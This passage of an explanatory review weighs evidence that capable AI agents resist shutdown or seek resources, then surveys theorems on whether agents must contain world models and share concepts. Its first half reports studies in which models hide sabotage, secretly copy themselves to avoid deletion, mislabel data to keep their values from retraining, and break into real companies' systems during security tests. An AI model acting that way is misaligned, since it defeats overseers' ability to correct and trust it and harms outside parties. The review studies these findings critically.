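There is less evidence that the behaviour extends across goals. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. They involved budget credits, a maintenance block and the machine that was about to close, so only one was about anything like survival. In a follow-up on these three tasks, two Gemini models took the shortcut 13 out of 18 times when the route was blocked. A simple reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 out of 18.

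### Would a model approve its own replacement?

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead of sabotage. They gave a model the test scores of an AI system already in use and of a proposed replacement, which scored slightly higher on average. The model had to recommend keeping the old system or switching, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the replacement, with the same scores both times.

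A model might reasonably think that a small improvement doesn't justify switching, but it should give the same answer in both roles. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays that system but recommends switching when it plays the replacement. Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%.

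To find out which role distorted the judgement, Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to compare the two systems as an outside observer. The models' choices as observer generally matched their choices as the replacement. The models with the highest rates often chose differently as the old system, so most of their inconsistency came from that role. Reasoning before answering lowered the rate a lot, from 85.6% to 41.6% for the small model Qwen3-8B.

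The experiment shows a bias, but it is poor evidence for instrumental convergence. The prompt gives the model a role, and the model may simply argue for the side it was assigned. The replacement is also better at the job, so an agent that only wanted the job done well would have a reason to step aside, unless the drawbacks of switching outweighed the benefit. Resistance would make instrumental sense for an agent whose goals the replacement did not share, but the experiment does not give the model such a goal.

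A low rate doesn't always show good judgement either. When the researchers used real models' names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including some with lower scores.

### Looking for the worst behaviour

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful behaviour in simulated workplaces and estimated how often it recurred. In one transcript, Gemini was instructed to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began to do so, Gemini copied its memory files to a public site, saying it could not risk deletion. When asked to remove the backup, it took down a visible appeal for help and made a secret copy. Bostrom's thesis predicts this kind of behaviour, but the researchers give no rate for it.

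One test measured sabotage in a fictional AI company. The model's team was about to run a training experiment, which the model had objected to because it would remove an AI's ability to withdraw consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once. The other ten models never hid one in 200 runs, although all of them sometimes interfered openly. In this scenario, the models were defending an ethical position, not their own survival or resources.

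Another experiment is closer to an item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's current goals. Models labeled transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when told that the correct label would be used to train future models out of such refusals, but only 3.3% of the time when told that the opposite label would be used that way. The transcripts were the same, so the model's answer depended on how it was told the label would be used.

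The prompt did not say whether the training would affect Opus 4.8 or another Claude model, so the goal it protected may not strictly have been its own. Opus 4.8 would also have been permitted to object by declining to answer. When explicitly given that option, it still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time.

### Differences between developers and generations

The ranking of developers changes from test to test:

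| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown despite an instruction to comply (Palisade) | – | GPT-5: 0%; o3: 2% | – | Grok 4: 72% |
| Taking shortcuts (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) | Opus 4.6: 0% | GPT-5.5: 0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 16.7% | – |
| Self-preservation rate (Migliarini and colleagues) | Sonnet 4.5: 3.5% | GPT-5.2: 61.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 26.7% | Grok 4 Fast: 77.7% |
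| Hidden sabotage (Lynch and colleagues) | Opus 4.8: 0% | GPT-5.5: 0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 55% | Grok 4.3: 0% |
| Wrong labels (Lynch and colleagues) | Opus 4.8: 74.4% | GPT-5.5: 11.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1.1% | – |

Claude models did well on most of these tests but had the highest rates of wrong labels, while Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the reverse pattern. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures. They refined each scenario against particular models, and chose the labelling transcripts because those transcripts involved values that Claude models tend to defend. A low rate for another developer's models may only mean that nobody has found a scenario that triggers the behaviour.

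Newer models are not consistently better or worse. The self-preservation rate was 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 61.3% for its successor, GPT-5.2. Blackmail rates, however, fell in Anthropic's models. Chin reports that training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 65% to 19%, and that more recent Claude models are at or near zero on the original test. Some of that improvement may depend on the models recognising that they are being tested. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being under evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

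Large differences between models count against the claim that every capable system resists shutdown or grabs resources. In the experiment with shortcuts, models completed 98.9% of tasks when the official route was open, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Zero cases in 168 attempts is compatible with a true rate of around 2%, so we can't conclude that these two models never would. But showing that capable systems must behave this way would require finding the behaviour in all capable models, and nobody has found that.

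A claim about a tendency can still be true despite these differences. A deadline gives students a reason to copy each other's work, but schools can differ enormously in how many students do it. Similarly, a goal can give a model a reason to resist shutdown while its training or instructions give it a stronger reason to comply. Researchers can test this by changing how useful the behaviour is to the same model, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did. Their results support a modest tendency to take useful shortcuts, but provide much less evidence about survival in particular.

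### Break-ins during security tests

Simulations do not settle how models behave when their actions affect real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published an assessment of what had gone wrong. In each case, Claude's exercise was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

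Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed a phone number to register an email address, and tried to pay for one by using payment credentials and finding cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found another way to register, published harmful software in a public library, and gained access to a real company's database.

Claude was looking for money to pay for something it needed, so its behaviour was instrumental in the narrow sense of acquiring resources as a means to an end. But it was still trying to solve the exercise, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to evade oversight and no coordination between copies. An agent seeking power, in the sense of the theorems about keeping options open, would also have reason to collect resources it could use for other goals later.

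Two of the other incidents also fit persistence better than a drive to survive or gain power. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, which would be odd for a model that wanted to keep running, and broke into outside systems after that failed. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real, although it usually carried on when researchers re-ran the episode from earlier points.

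Anthropic at first blamed operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks Claude interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. In re-runs with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

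Persistence can be dangerous without any wish for power. Chin points out that an agent has to get past obstacles to be useful on a long project, and may come to treat human correction as one of them. Palisade's researchers have suggested that training on maths and coding encourages this by rewarding models mainly for correct final answers.

### How much do these experiments show?

Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future models will probably do so unless developers intervene. He rejects the further step to the claim that future models will probably resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He has four objections to using Palisade's study to support that step:

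- The task involved no significant harm, let alone a catastrophe.
- It was one study of one task.
- Resistance that persisted despite instructions was largely confined to Grok 4, one of 13 models.
- Clearer instructions eliminated resistance in the three models that Google DeepMind tested.

He also expects models to respond better to an urgent request with good reasons than to an unexplained announcement in the middle of a task.

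The objection about a single study has weakened, because experiments with other tasks have also found models breaking rules to reach a goal. The objection about catastrophe is as strong as before, because none of the experiments shows that a model would cause a disaster to avoid shutdown, and telling models that the task was critical did not make them take more shortcuts.

The main reply is that weak effects may grow. Chin argues that the tendency will not disappear just because today's models are too weak to act on it effectively. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post expects instrumental reasoning to strengthen as developers train models on longer tasks. He doubts that anyone can list every unwanted method in a prompt, since a model told to permit shutdown might still report its users to the government. A member of the DeepMind team answered that more capable models should also be better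 at understanding general constraints, such as never doing anything their creators would disapprove of if fully informed.

Current evidence on whether self-preservation increases with capability is mixed. In Palisade's study, when models had no instruction to allow shutdown, the most capable ones resisted most, which suggests that it does. But Migliarini and colleagues found high and low self-preservation rates among both strong and weak models, and more reasoning usually reduced the rate.

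All the shutdown tests with maths problems gave the model its goal in the prompt, where another sentence could override it. A commenter proposed training a goal into a model instead, then testing whether the model resists shutdown when shutdown conflicts with that goal. A member of Google DeepMind's team replied that he would expect stronger resistance in that case.

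## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

An agent that keeps its options open or works around a shutdown needs some way to predict the results of its actions. Many researchers infer that any capable agent, whatever its goals, must contain a model of its world. Several theorems support versions of this claim, but they use different definitions of a model and assume different levels of competence in the agent.

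### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems is about *regulators*, devices such as thermostats that keep an outcome steady. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) announced a proof that any regulator as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that it has the same structure. They inferred in their abstract that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment to be good at keeping its owner alive.

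John Wentworth writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the paper presenting the theorem may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematics paper. In the theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. For example, a heating controller responds to the weather outside, and the weather and the heating setting together determine the indoor temperature. The regulator's task is to make the outcome as predictable as possible, so a controller that holds the room at exactly 40 °C is as good as one that holds it at 20 °C.

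Suppose in freezing weather the controller sometimes picks a setting that gives 20 °C and sometimes one that gives 21 °C. It could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the setting that gives whichever temperature is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each state of the system. If two settings give that outcome, a regulator without needless randomness always uses the same one. Its response is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby count any such function as a model.

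By that definition, a device that copies the system's state to its output is a model of the system. Richens and colleagues add that the function can be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing in every state also qualifies. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state perfectly. Wentworth shows how to remove this assumption and let the regulator work from sensor data. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves *as if* it estimated the state and then responded to its estimate, but a device can behave this way without estimating anything.

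Wentworth also gives conditions under which the regulator must store an estimate. Suppose you look at the sky in the morning and write the shortest note that will let you make the best decisions in the afternoon, when you can no longer see the sky. If your only decision is whether to cancel a picnic, and you should cancel when rain is more likely than not, the note can be the same for a 30% chance of rain as for a 40% chance. But if someone will offer you an umbrella at a price you don't yet know, and getting wet is as bad as paying $10, the difference can matter. At $3.50, you should buy the umbrella if the chance is 40% and refuse it if the chance is 30%. If the price could be anything, the note has to include the probability itself.

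Wentworth's result generalises this example. If later information can determine which of enough different problems the regulator faces, an optimal regulator that stores as little as possible must store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, in some encoding. The requirement to store as little as possible is essential, because someone who kept a photograph of the sky could decide just as well in the afternoon without having recorded any probability.

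Virgo and colleagues defended the 1970 slogan by treating the model as part of an observer's description of the agent, so their theorem applies to doorstops as well as to intelligent agents. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state that the pair never leaves once inside it. If a room is always between 19 and 21 °C when its thermostat has the heating on, and between 20 and 22 °C when the heating is off, an observer can attribute to the thermostat the belief that the room is in the first range when the heating is on and in the second when it is off. These beliefs are lists of possibilities without probabilities. After each action and sensor reading, the list must still include every state that remains possible, although the agent may "forget" information and adopt a longer list than it needs.

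The proof is short because the attributed beliefs restate the set of acceptable combinations. Conant and Ashby concluded that engineers might as well start every regulator by building a model. Virgo and colleagues disagree, because a person can make a doorstop without modelling the door.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour does not require internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues set out to show that agents with enough general competence must learn a model of the world, whatever their design. Their theorem is about the agent's real environment, not a description that an observer chooses.

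The environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 54% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves 60% of the time.

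Suppose such an agent is a robot facing a heavy door that opens on a fraction P = 0.3 of pushes. An observer who doesn't know P can find it from the robot's choices as follows.

1. The observer gives the robot an either-or goal. It can press a left button and then get the door to open on at most r of ten pushes, or press a right button and then get it to open on more than r of them.
2. The robot cannot influence how often a push works, so it should choose the likelier option. The chance of more than two openings is about 62%, so for r = 2 it presses right. The chance of at most three is about 65%, so for r = 3 it presses left.
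3. The observer notes where the robot switches. If an optimal robot switches between r = 2 and r = 3, P must be between about 0.26 and 0.36. More pushes would narrow this range.
4. The observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

An imperfect robot's choices tell us less about P. For r = 2, the wrong option succeeds 38% of the time, about 62% of the best possible rate. A robot with δ = 0.1 must still choose correctly, but one with δ = 0.4 may choose either option, so the point where it switches gives a less precise estimate of P.

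The theorem states that the policy of any agent with failure rate δ at depth n determines an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when P = 0.5. When P = 0.01, it is at most about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the estimate might not distinguish a rare event from an impossible one. Richens and colleagues accept this and conclude that imperfect agents need only learn the more common transitions. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but if it maintains that rate up to a depth of 901, the bound is also about 0.07.

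The paper also proves that the result fails for short-sighted agents. If every goal must be met immediately after the agent's first action, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. A robot that knows pushing a door is more likely to work than pulling it can choose correctly without knowing whether pushing works 30% or 90% of the time. No procedure can extract a useful bound on any transition probability from such an agent's policy.

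To test the method, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret was at most 0.04. This suggests that the method can work on agents that fail at some goals, but the evidence comes from one small artificial environment.

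### What if the agent is good at only some things?

Real agents usually perform unevenly, and an imperfect agent may be unable to avoid this. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no suboptimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless can keep its failure rate below any fixed limit at every depth. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 1% worse than the best at each step of a long task has less than half the best possible chance of success after 69 steps. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still applies at any depth where the agent meets the limit, but such an agent cannot reach the arbitrarily accurate model that their bound guarantees as depth grows.

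Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. The error is then at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

for δ below 0.5. Here are the two bounds for n = 101 and δ = 0.1:

| True probability P | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.017 |
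| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.007 |

The new bound is tighter here, but part of it doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. The procedure also takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can confirm that an agent understands a transition that engineers have already measured, such as the step where a web agent submits a checkout form, but it doesn't show what the agent knows about everything else. Lu and colleagues point out that an agent can often succeed with a completely wrong model of the parts of the world that don't matter to its task.

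### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

The theorem applies to agents that act at random only if δ is below 0.5. An agent that answers every either-or question by flipping a coin succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, so its δ is at most 0.5 even though it knows nothing about P. An agent with δ below 0.5 must favour the likelier option whenever one option is much likelier than the other. With 100 trials and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.08 if δ = 0.1 and about 0.14 if δ = 0.45.

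Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "Exactly three openings in ten pushes" can be met by 120 different sequences, whereas Cifuentes offers the agent only two, such as one opening or several failures in a row. If P = 0.3, three failures in a row have a 34% chance, so an optimal agent prefers them to a single opening. Four failures have only a 24% chance, so it prefers the opening. These two choices are enough to show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

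The theorem for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot with no working sensors can wander at random, and since its goals have no time limit, it will eventually push the door as many times as the goal requires. Only its first choice takes skill, and for that it needs to know P and do some arithmetic. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd, because the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent for which all states look alike could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Adding a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

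### Average performance and memory

Nayebi handles hidden states by having the agent bet on whether an observable event will follow a given series of actions, so the result does not depend on states the agent never sees. He also requires only low *average* regret over these bets, which is easier to measure than a guarantee about every bet.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. An agent that bets on it four times out of five, and against it otherwise, wins 68% of its bets. The best possible rate is 80%, so its regret is 1 − 0.68/0.80 = 0.15. If its regret is only 0.05, it makes the wrong bet less than 7% of the time. But if the event has a 51% chance, an agent that always makes the wrong bet has a regret of only about 0.04. An agent with low regret must therefore usually bet correctly when one outcome is much more likely, but it may often bet wrongly when the chances are nearly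 even.

Even perfect bets of this kind show only whether a probability is above or below 50%. Nayebi proves that an observer cannot in general recover the probabilities from them. To do so, the observer has to offer the agent choices between a bet on the event and lotteries with different known odds. If the agent prefers the bet to a 70% lottery but prefers a 75% lottery to the bet, it assigns the event a probability between 70% and 75%. These lotteries serve the same purpose as the umbrella's unknown price in the earlier example.

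An agent that can't see everything may need a memory. Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look identical. The door ahead is unlocked with a probability of 80% in the first corridor and 20% in the second, and the robot must bet on whether the door is unlocked. If its memory is in the same state in both corridors, it has to bet the same way in both, and its regret averages 0.375 however it mixes its bets. A robot with lower average regret must therefore remember something that distinguishes the corridors, such as the turn it took to get there.

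Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for agents that must act well in several environments without being told which one they are in. A nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between two environments if they require incompatible actions in the same state, but it need not differ if one action is good enough in both. This kind of memory is not a full model. To recover the transition probabilities from it, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that it also contains enough information to answer further questions designed to test those probabilities.

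A model recovered by these methods can also leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose that half of all patients recover whether or not they take a drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so they cannot settle whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Nayebi proves that an agent can answer all his questions about the effects of actions perfectly without revealing the answers to counterfactual questions like this one.

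### When two agents must remember the same things

Nayebi derives further results by changing the tasks. If the best answer to the same question depends on a hidden, lasting condition, an agent with low regret must keep track of that condition. For example, an animal's best response to a rustle in the grass might depend on whether predators are in the area. Nayebi compares the persistent internal variables that track such conditions to the role of emotions in regulating behaviour. He presents this as a claim about how an agent is organised, not about what it feels.

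His convergence result is that two agents must make the same distinctions if their average regret approaches zero. It applies only if the agents have the same tasks and minimal memories. A memory is minimal if it distinguishes two histories only when some question calls for different confident answers after them. The tasks must also test every such difference. When these conditions hold, the agents' memory states correspond one to one.

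The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agents' memories are minimal. Suppose one robot remembers only which corridor it is in, and another also remembers the colour of the walls, which makes no difference to any of its bets. Both can bet perfectly, but their memories do not correspond one to one. Training does not necessarily remove this extra information. Even when the memory states do correspond, the two agents may encode them very differently, so the result doesn't imply that two networks would score highly on the usual measures of similarity. It also requires the agents to have the same tasks, unlike the theorems about natural latents, which concern concepts that different minds might share.

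### Twenty bits about the world

An agent that is good at only one task may reveal far less about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate exactly how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They regard the goals that Richens and colleagues use as unnatural, and instead consider an agent that maximises a single reward function over states, as is standard in reinforcement learning.

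The observer starts by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal. With N states and M actions, there are M^N policies that always take the same action in the same state. Harwood and colleagues prove that each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of some actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Ties are rare enough to ignore. Learning the optimal policy therefore leaves one in M^N of the possible environments, which gives the observer N log₂ M bits of information.

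With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits. A full model of that environment has 360 independent probabilities, and recording each as one of 100 values would take about 2,400 bits. The 20-bit figure holds for every reward function that does not treat all states alike, whether the reward is summed over a fixed period, discounted over time or averaged over an endless future.

The policy written out as a table is also exactly twenty bits long, with two bits for the action in each of the ten states. The result therefore means that every entry in the table carries information about the environment, because an optimal agent has to choose the right action in every state and the environment determines which action is right. But the agent may contain nothing except the table, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of any internal model. They also leave open how much information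 the policy contains when an agent is only nearly optimal, chooses at random or has a memory.

### Is competence at these goals already knowledge?

A sceptic could say that the theorem of Richens and colleagues is nearly circular. "Choose whether this door will open on at most 30 of the next 100 pushes, or on more" is barely a goal. It is mainly a question about P, and an agent that answers it correctly for every possible threshold obviously knows P. Cifuentes's robot without sensors strengthens the objection. The robot can't find the door on purpose or tell when it has finished, so the theorem tests only its ability to answer the question.

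The theorem is still informative because its premise is about how often the agent succeeds, which engineers can measure, and its conclusion is about what information the policy must contain. It doesn't assume that the agent is rational or has beliefs, whereas Savage's theorem about expected utility in effect does. Savage's approach can also assign beliefs to an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing about its surroundings. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would force agents to learn the same information, and their experiment gives some evidence that the exact premise isn't needed.

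The sceptic is right, however, that the theorem does not apply to every agent we would normally call capable. An excellent mechanic needs to know that rusty bolts sometimes break and what to do when they do, but she may have no idea whether a rusty bolt is more likely to break on at most 12 of 100 attempts or on more than 12, because she has never needed to know. Nayebi's version of the claim allows for this, since his theorems imply only that an agent must make the distinctions its tasks test. Whether a capable agent needs a *detailed* model therefore depends on whether its tasks require the details.

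### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that if an agent passes all the tests, its policy encodes a model. They say the theorem does not prove that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

An observer can recover an environment's transition probabilities from an agent that only follows lookup tables and never calculates or compares probabilities. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 thresholds for each combination, an engineer who knows the probabilities can list the right answers to all 200,000 either-or questions. Another 400 entries tell the agent which action to take in each state to get to any other. An agent that follows these tables is optimal at all the goals in the proof, and its choices reveal every transition probability.

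The table is a model in a clumsy notation, since the number of times "more than" is the right answer for a transition is roughly 100 times its probability. This is why the theorem holds. But when given a goal that isn't in the table, the agent cannot work out what to do, although a planner using the same probabilities could. The theorem does not establish that the agent contains a model in Kennaway's sense, made of internal signals that correspond to features of the world.

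A better argument against the table is that it would be too large, as in Harwood's result about program length. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical table could cover all goals of even moderate depth. An agent of limited size that was competent at all of them would plausibly use something like a model. However, nobody has derived that from the theorem, whose proof needs only a small subset of the goals.

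Researchers can test directly whether an agent uses a model by examining its internals. In some studies of game-playing networks, they found patterns that represented the state of the board, changed them, and checked whether the network then played as if the board had changed. Richens and colleagues don't need access to the agent's internals, and they apply the same procedure to every agent, so the information they extract cannot come from the procedure itself. But their method can miss knowledge. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly, it may fail the goals, and then the theorem guarantees nothing about what it knows.

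### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

Trained networks provide some evidence about which world models form in practice. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths very accurately. They then tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which a planet's path results from the force of gravity.

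Their test, called an *inductive bias probe*, examines how a network extrapolates from a small amount of new information. They gave the network a little further training on the exact force acting on a planet at each point of its path. A network that already relied on Newton's laws should have learned this easily and applied it correctly elsewhere. Instead, the formula they found to fit the network's force predictions was a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study of why this happened, compares the network to Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits accurately but lacked Newton's explanation for them. It reports that the forces did not emerge even in a network about the size of the language model GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

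These experiments do not contradict the theorems. A network that predicts a planet's next position has a predictive model in much the same sense that Richens and colleagues use, although it takes no actions. It lacks the simple law that a physicist would use, but its original training did not require it to learn the force. A defender could add that the network might contain the force in a form that a little extra training doesn't bring out. Still, the experiments count against the assumption that any system that predicts well must have found the same explanation we did. A model extracted from a capable agent might be accurate on the agent's own tasks but a poor guide to what would happen under very different conditions.

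### From capability to consciousness

Nayebi's paper makes no claim that capable agents are conscious, because he thinks that theories of consciousness need more evidence. He has, however, suggested elsewhere that robust agency may imply at least a minimal form of consciousness. His argument has two steps:

- **Capable agents must have certain internal structures**, such as predictive models, memory and variables that track lasting conditions. Nayebi has proved this for agents with low regret on suitable tasks.
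- **An agent with these structures is conscious.** Nayebi stresses that nobody has proved this, and describes it as a major open question.

He finds the second step plausible for two main reasons. First, he argues that an agent must model itself as well as the world to predict the results of its own actions accurately. Second, people are conscious even though their brains are not all wired the same way, which suggests that the exact wiring matters less than what the system computes. He assumes that consciousness is a kind of computation, which many philosophers dispute.

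The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell has objected that how these components are connected might matter for consciousness. Nayebi thinks this unlikely but does not rule it out. The argument about self-models has a further weakness, which is that the theorems require an agent to predict what follows from an action but not to represent who is acting. A chess program, for example, can predict the position after each of its possible moves without representing anything about itself, because a move is just an input to its calculation.

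## Must different minds use the same concepts?

Two agents can predict the world equally well and still think about it in different terms. One might predict a forest fire by tracking trees, and the other by tracking quantities that no human language has a word for. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the general problem that theories with exactly the same testable predictions can have completely different internal structures. John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that different minds mostly use the same concepts in practice, because the physical world favours some concepts over others.

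In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away from the system.
- *Convergence*: many different kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts of everyday human thought and language.

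Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. Convergence is more mathematical, and he hopes to prove theorems about it, although experiments may have to show which theorems are worth proving. Despite its name, convergence is a typicality claim, because it is about many kinds of mind and not about a trend with capability. When a commenter asked which minds he meant, Wentworth said he wasn't sure exactly, but that it had something to do with limited computing power and with evolution, broadly enough defined to include neural network training. Another reader complained that this makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can dismiss any counterexample as an exception.

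A gear illustrates abstractability. It contains a huge number of moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's angle, which summarizes them. Wentworth attributes such summaries mainly to chaos. If balls bounce around in a closed box without losing energy, small uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can say where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so an observer making predictions much later can use only these.

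The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who had worked on the same idea independently, explains why even a superintelligence might need such concepts. Suppose we ask how fast one particular particle in a gas will be moving a long time from now. Someone could work it out if they knew the starting state precisely enough and had enough computing power to simulate every collision. The best anyone else can do is use a standard probability distribution that depends only on the particles' average energy. Being somewhat cleverer than a human physicist doesn't help, so a superintelligence that can't run the full simulation also needs energy, or something equivalent, in its model.

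The hope is that "tree" and "window" are like "energy" in this respect. People care about trees and other people, not about the quantum states that make them up. If an AI's model of the world already contained concepts for the things we care about, we could use those concepts to tell it what we want.

### A theorem about translation

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about when one agent's concepts must be contained in another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a gas. They agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but each explains the observations with a different hidden variable. Alice's variable, A, and Bob's, B, may be quite different.

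Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. The first is *mediation*, which means that A explains all the dependence between the two parts. Once we know A, neither part tells us anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A).

The other condition is *redundancy*, which means that we can work out A from either part alone. For some functions f₁ and f₂,

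A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Suppose a shop prints two receipts for the same purchase. Both show the total, and each has its own random serial number. The total is a natural latent because we can read it off either receipt (redundancy) and, once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one receipt from the other (mediation). The total together with the first serial number fails redundancy, because the second receipt doesn't show that number. Knowing only whether the total is above £20 fails mediation, because we could still learn the exact amount on one receipt from the other.

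The theorem states that if A is a natural latent and B satisfies mediation, then B determines A. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could in principle work out the value of Alice's. The proof is short:

1. Fix any value of B. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. f₁(X₁) depends only on X₁, and f₂(X₂) only on X₂, so these two are independent as well.
3. By redundancy, they are always equal.
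4. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies. If each could be 5 or 6, they would sometimes come out as 5 and 6.
5. So for each value of B there is only one possible value of A.

Bob's variable may contain much more than Alice's, such as the total and both serial numbers, so translation is guaranteed only from his variable to hers. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each variable determines the other, and they differ only in how they label the same possibilities.

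Wentworth and Lorell also prove that these conditions are the most general ones that guarantee a translation. Alice doesn't know which variable Bob uses. He could use X₁, which satisfies mediation because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. To be sure of a translation, Alice therefore needs a variable that X₁ determines. Bob could equally use X₂, so X₂ must also determine her variable, as the redundancy condition requires.

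This argument assumes that Alice's own variable satisfies mediation. A commenter pointed out that without this assumption she could use a constant, which would translate perfectly but explain nothing. The result also covers every possible Bob, including one who just memorises his observations. If Alice knew more about how Bob thinks, a weaker condition might be enough.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version. Let H(A | X₁) be the uncertainty about A that remains after seeing X₁, measured in bits. It is 0 if X₁ settles the matter and 1 if A is still as uncertain as the toss of a fair coin. Suppose that neither H(A | X₁) nor H(A | X₂) is more than r, and that B leaves at most m bits of dependence between X₁ and X₂. Then

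H(A | B) ≤ m + 2r.

If Alice's variable is nearly redundant and Bob's nearly mediates, Bob's variable nearly determines hers.

### From single flips to long batches

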